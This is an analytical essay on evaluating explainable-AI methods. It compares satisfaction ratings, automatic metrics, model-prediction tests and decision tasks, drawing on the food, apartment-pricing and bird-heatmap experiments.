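trust score = distance to the nearest other class / distance to the predicted class

Across all 85 explanations, the trust score had a correlation of 0.31 with the average rating. The other six metrics had correlations weaker than 0.1. These correlations were low partly because opposite patterns cancelled out. Several metrics correlated negatively with ratings for mushrooms, some as strongly as −0.64, but positively for obesity. For heart disease, no correlation was significant.

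The direction of these correlations is uncertain. Participants gave ratings on a scale from 1 ("definitely yes") to 4 ("definitely no"), so a low number was a good rating. The paper concludes from the negative correlations that people preferred mushroom explanations with fewer changes. It doesn't mention reversing the scale, and if the scale wasn't reversed, the correlations would mean that people preferred more changes. Either way, no metric worked consistently across the three subjects.

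The team also tried all 127 possible combinations of the metrics. They trained several kinds of model to predict the ratings and tested them on explanations left out of the training, using

R² = 1 − (squared error of the model / squared error of always guessing the average rating)

A negative value means that guessing the average would have worked better. The best kind of model averaged −0.47. In the paper's detailed example, predicting satisfaction with heart-disease explanations, the best combination used three metrics and reached 0.33. Adding more metrics made the predictions worse.

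The study had only 25 to 30 explanations per subject, so the models had very little to learn from, and it could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more. People also disagreed a good deal about individual explanations, which limits how well any metric could do. The study is good evidence that none of these metrics can replace people's ratings, but weaker evidence that the metrics are unrelated to them. Kim and colleagues similarly found almost no correlation between how well a heatmap covered the object and people's confidence in the model's prediction.

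Even a perfect match with ratings wouldn't show that a metric measures understanding. A metric that exactly matched people's satisfaction ratings for the pension agent would score the empty explanations as highly as the useful ones. In the counterfactual study, a single underlying score accounted for 74% of the variation in answers to the five questions, which may mean that people formed a general impression of each explanation and gave much the same answer to every question.

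### Predicting a model and deciding with its help

Prediction tests avoid many of these problems. But most people consult a model to make a decision, such as whether to grant a loan, and predicting the model's output is at best a step towards that. The blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* calls explanations a means to an end and criticises researchers for testing them against criteria unrelated to any task.

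*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) used the same 24 photographs of food in a prediction test and a decision test. A simulated AI classified each plate by whether fat made up more than a certain share of its nutrients, and it was right 75% of the time. One kind of explanation showed four plates that the AI had identified as similar, and the other listed the main ingredients it had recognised.

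In the prediction test, 183 people saw the true fat content and an explanation, then predicted the AI's answer. In the decision test, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's answer with an explanation, which was of one kind for half of the photographs and the other kind for the rest. The others saw the answer without an explanation, or no answer.

| | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
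|---|---|---|
| Prediction test: AI's answer predicted correctly | 64% | 64% |
| Prediction test: people who preferred this kind | 62% | 38% |
| Decision test: people right when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Decision test: people right when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Decision test: people who preferred this kind | 37% | 63% |

The prediction test found no difference between the two kinds of explanation. In the decision test, people were much better at rejecting the AI's mistakes when they saw photographs of similar plates than when they saw a list of ingredients. For example, the AI once mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and the photographs of fries made the mistake easy to see. Yet most people in the decision test preferred the list of ingredients. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

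Overall accuracy almost hid this difference. If the AI is right with probability a, people are right about a share h of the cases it gets right and a share r of those it gets wrong, then

accuracy = a × h + (1 − a) × r

similar plates: 0.75 × 0.78 + 0.25 × 0.63 = 0.74

list of ingredients: 0.75 × 0.81 + 0.25 × 0.48 = 0.73

With similar plates, people did 15 points better on the cases the AI got wrong but less than two points better overall, because the AI's mistakes were rare and people did slightly worse on the other cases. Reporting only the average can easily hide an explanation's effect on the cases where people most need it.

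The experiment is weaker evidence against prediction tests in general, because its prediction test was poorly suited to measuring what people had learned. Participants knew the true fat content, so anyone who gave the true answer would have predicted the AI correctly 75% of the time, 11 percentage points better than the average participant. The explanations also differed slightly between the two tests, and each person saw only three of the AI's mistakes with each kind of explanation. The experiment shows that a prediction test can miss a difference that matters for decisions, but not how often this happens.

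### Simple models and missed mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* reports four experiments with 3,800 people and a more demanding prediction test. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Some had a model that used only floor area and the number of bathrooms, and others had one that used eight features. Half of each group saw the formula and half saw only the model's price. The two models gave the same price for nearly all the apartments, so the groups differed only in how the researchers presented the model.

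For each apartment, people first guessed the model's price. They then saw it and gave their own estimate of what the apartment had sold for. If m is the model's price, g the guess and e the person's own estimate, then

simulation error = |m − g|

deviation = |m − e|

Suppose a person guesses that the model will predict $1.0 million, the model predicts $1.2 million, and the person then estimates the apartment's value at $1.1 million. The simulation error is $200,000, the gap between the guess and the model's prediction. The deviation is $100,000, the gap between the person's own estimate and that prediction. A small deviation is good for ordinary apartments, because the model was more accurate than people, but bad when the model has made a large mistake.

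People who saw the two-feature formula were best at predicting the model's prices, as the researchers expected. But on ordinary apartments, where following the model would have helped, they followed it no more closely than people who saw only the price from the eight-feature model. Being able to predict the model brought no visible benefit in these cases.

The researchers then included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its price was much too high. People who saw the formula stayed closer to the model's price than people who didn't, even though the formula showed how it priced bathrooms. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result. In both experiments, people who saw the formula also gave estimates further from the true sale price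 of a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms.

The experiments are strong evidence that a model can do well on a prediction test without helping people decide when to trust it. They don't show that being able to predict a model makes people worse at catching its mistakes, because the groups that saw a formula included both the easiest model to predict, with two features, and the hardest, with eight. The harm seems to have come from the extra information on the screen, and it appeared on only one or two odd apartments, which always came last.

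### Telling right outputs from wrong ones

Kim and colleagues tested more directly whether explanations help people notice errors. They recruited 950 people online for 19 small studies of four explanation methods. Grad-CAM and BagNet produce heatmaps. ProtoPNet matches parts of a photograph to similar patches from its training images, and ProtoTree arranges such matches in a decision tree. In one task, people saw a bird photograph with a single explanation and judged whether the model's prediction was correct. The researchers hid the species names so that people couldn't rely on what they knew about birds.

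| Explanation | Right predictions that people believed | Wrong predictions that people believed |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% |

People believed more than half of the wrong predictions with every kind of explanation. With Grad-CAM and ProtoTree, they believed wrong predictions almost as often as right ones. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. They may be right, but no group judged predictions without an explanation, so we can't tell from the study how much the explanations contributed. People may have believed the predictions because they assume that a model is usually correct.

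In another task, people saw four heatmaps of the same bird, each for a different possible species, with the names hidden. They tried to pick the heatmap for the correct species and the one for the species the model had predicted. When the model had misidentified the bird, people with Grad-CAM heatmaps found its prediction 53.6% of the time, but they found the correct species only 26.4% of the time, about as often as they would by guessing (25%).

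This is the clearest case of people predicting a model without being able to improve on it, because the same people answered both questions about the same photographs. The test was also unusually hard, because participants had no species names or pictures of the candidate species to compare. A birdwatcher with a field guide might have done much better.

Participants still valued the explanations. On average, they would switch to a model without explanations only if it was more accurate by about 6 percentage points for low-risk uses and about 11 points for high-risk ones.

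These comparisons are several years old, and most newer experiments cover only part of the question. Furby and colleagues and Bogani and colleagues tested decisions but not predictions. In 2025, Kares and colleagues compared ratings, tests of understanding and automatic metrics. Baer and colleagues note that which heatmap method came out best depended on which of the three was used.

Baer and colleagues accept that a prediction test may not forecast how well people and an AI will work together, but they regard prediction as a minimum requirement. They argue that an explanation is unlikely to improve decisions in practice if it can't help people predict a model in a simple, controlled task. This is reasonable for decisions that depend on knowing how the model behaves, but less convincing when the explanation exposes a mistake directly. Someone who sees that the AI has confused churros with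 fries can reject its answer without being able to predict how it will label the next plate.

### Why a poor decision doesn't prove poor understanding

Supporters of prediction tests can reply that decisions depend on much more than understanding. People may know how a model works and still trust it too much, be too inattentive, or lack the skill to judge the case themselves.

The later apartment experiments give this reply its best support. In one, people estimated every price before they heard about the model, and those who then saw the formula corrected its mistakes better than similar groups had in earlier experiments. In the last experiment, the researchers added a line of text pointing out that an apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared. The text drew attention to the apartment without adding anything about how the model worked, so people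 had probably failed earlier because they didn't notice the apartment was unusual, not because they didn't understand the model.

Effort can have a similar effect. People have to study the explanation in a prediction test, but when making a decision they can accept the AI's answer without studying the explanation. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that this is why people were worse at catching mistakes with the list of ingredients than with the similar plates, since participants in the prediction test had found the list more demanding. When the team asked 11 people to think aloud while making the same decisions, most preferred the similar plates, as people had in the prediction test. Talking may have made them examine the explanations more carefully, though 11 people are too few to establish this. *Not All Explanations Are Sought* (2026) suggests that regular users may also skip explanations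 because they feel they already know how a system works.

Good decisions also depend on prior skill. People who judged the plates without help were right only 46% of the time, no better than tossing a coin, so many of them would have struggled to correct the AI even if they had understood it perfectly. A dietitian could have made excellent decisions while ignoring the explanations.

For the same reasons, a good decision is weak evidence of understanding. People who saw explanations of the food AI were right 74% of the time, while someone who accepted every recommendation without reading anything would have been right 75%.

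A researcher could separate these possibilities by first measuring how well people decide alone, recording whether they look at the explanation, and having them predict the model's output before they decide. Someone who correctly predicts that the model will add $350,000 for a third bathroom, and still accepts its price, understands that part of the model but may know little about apartments.
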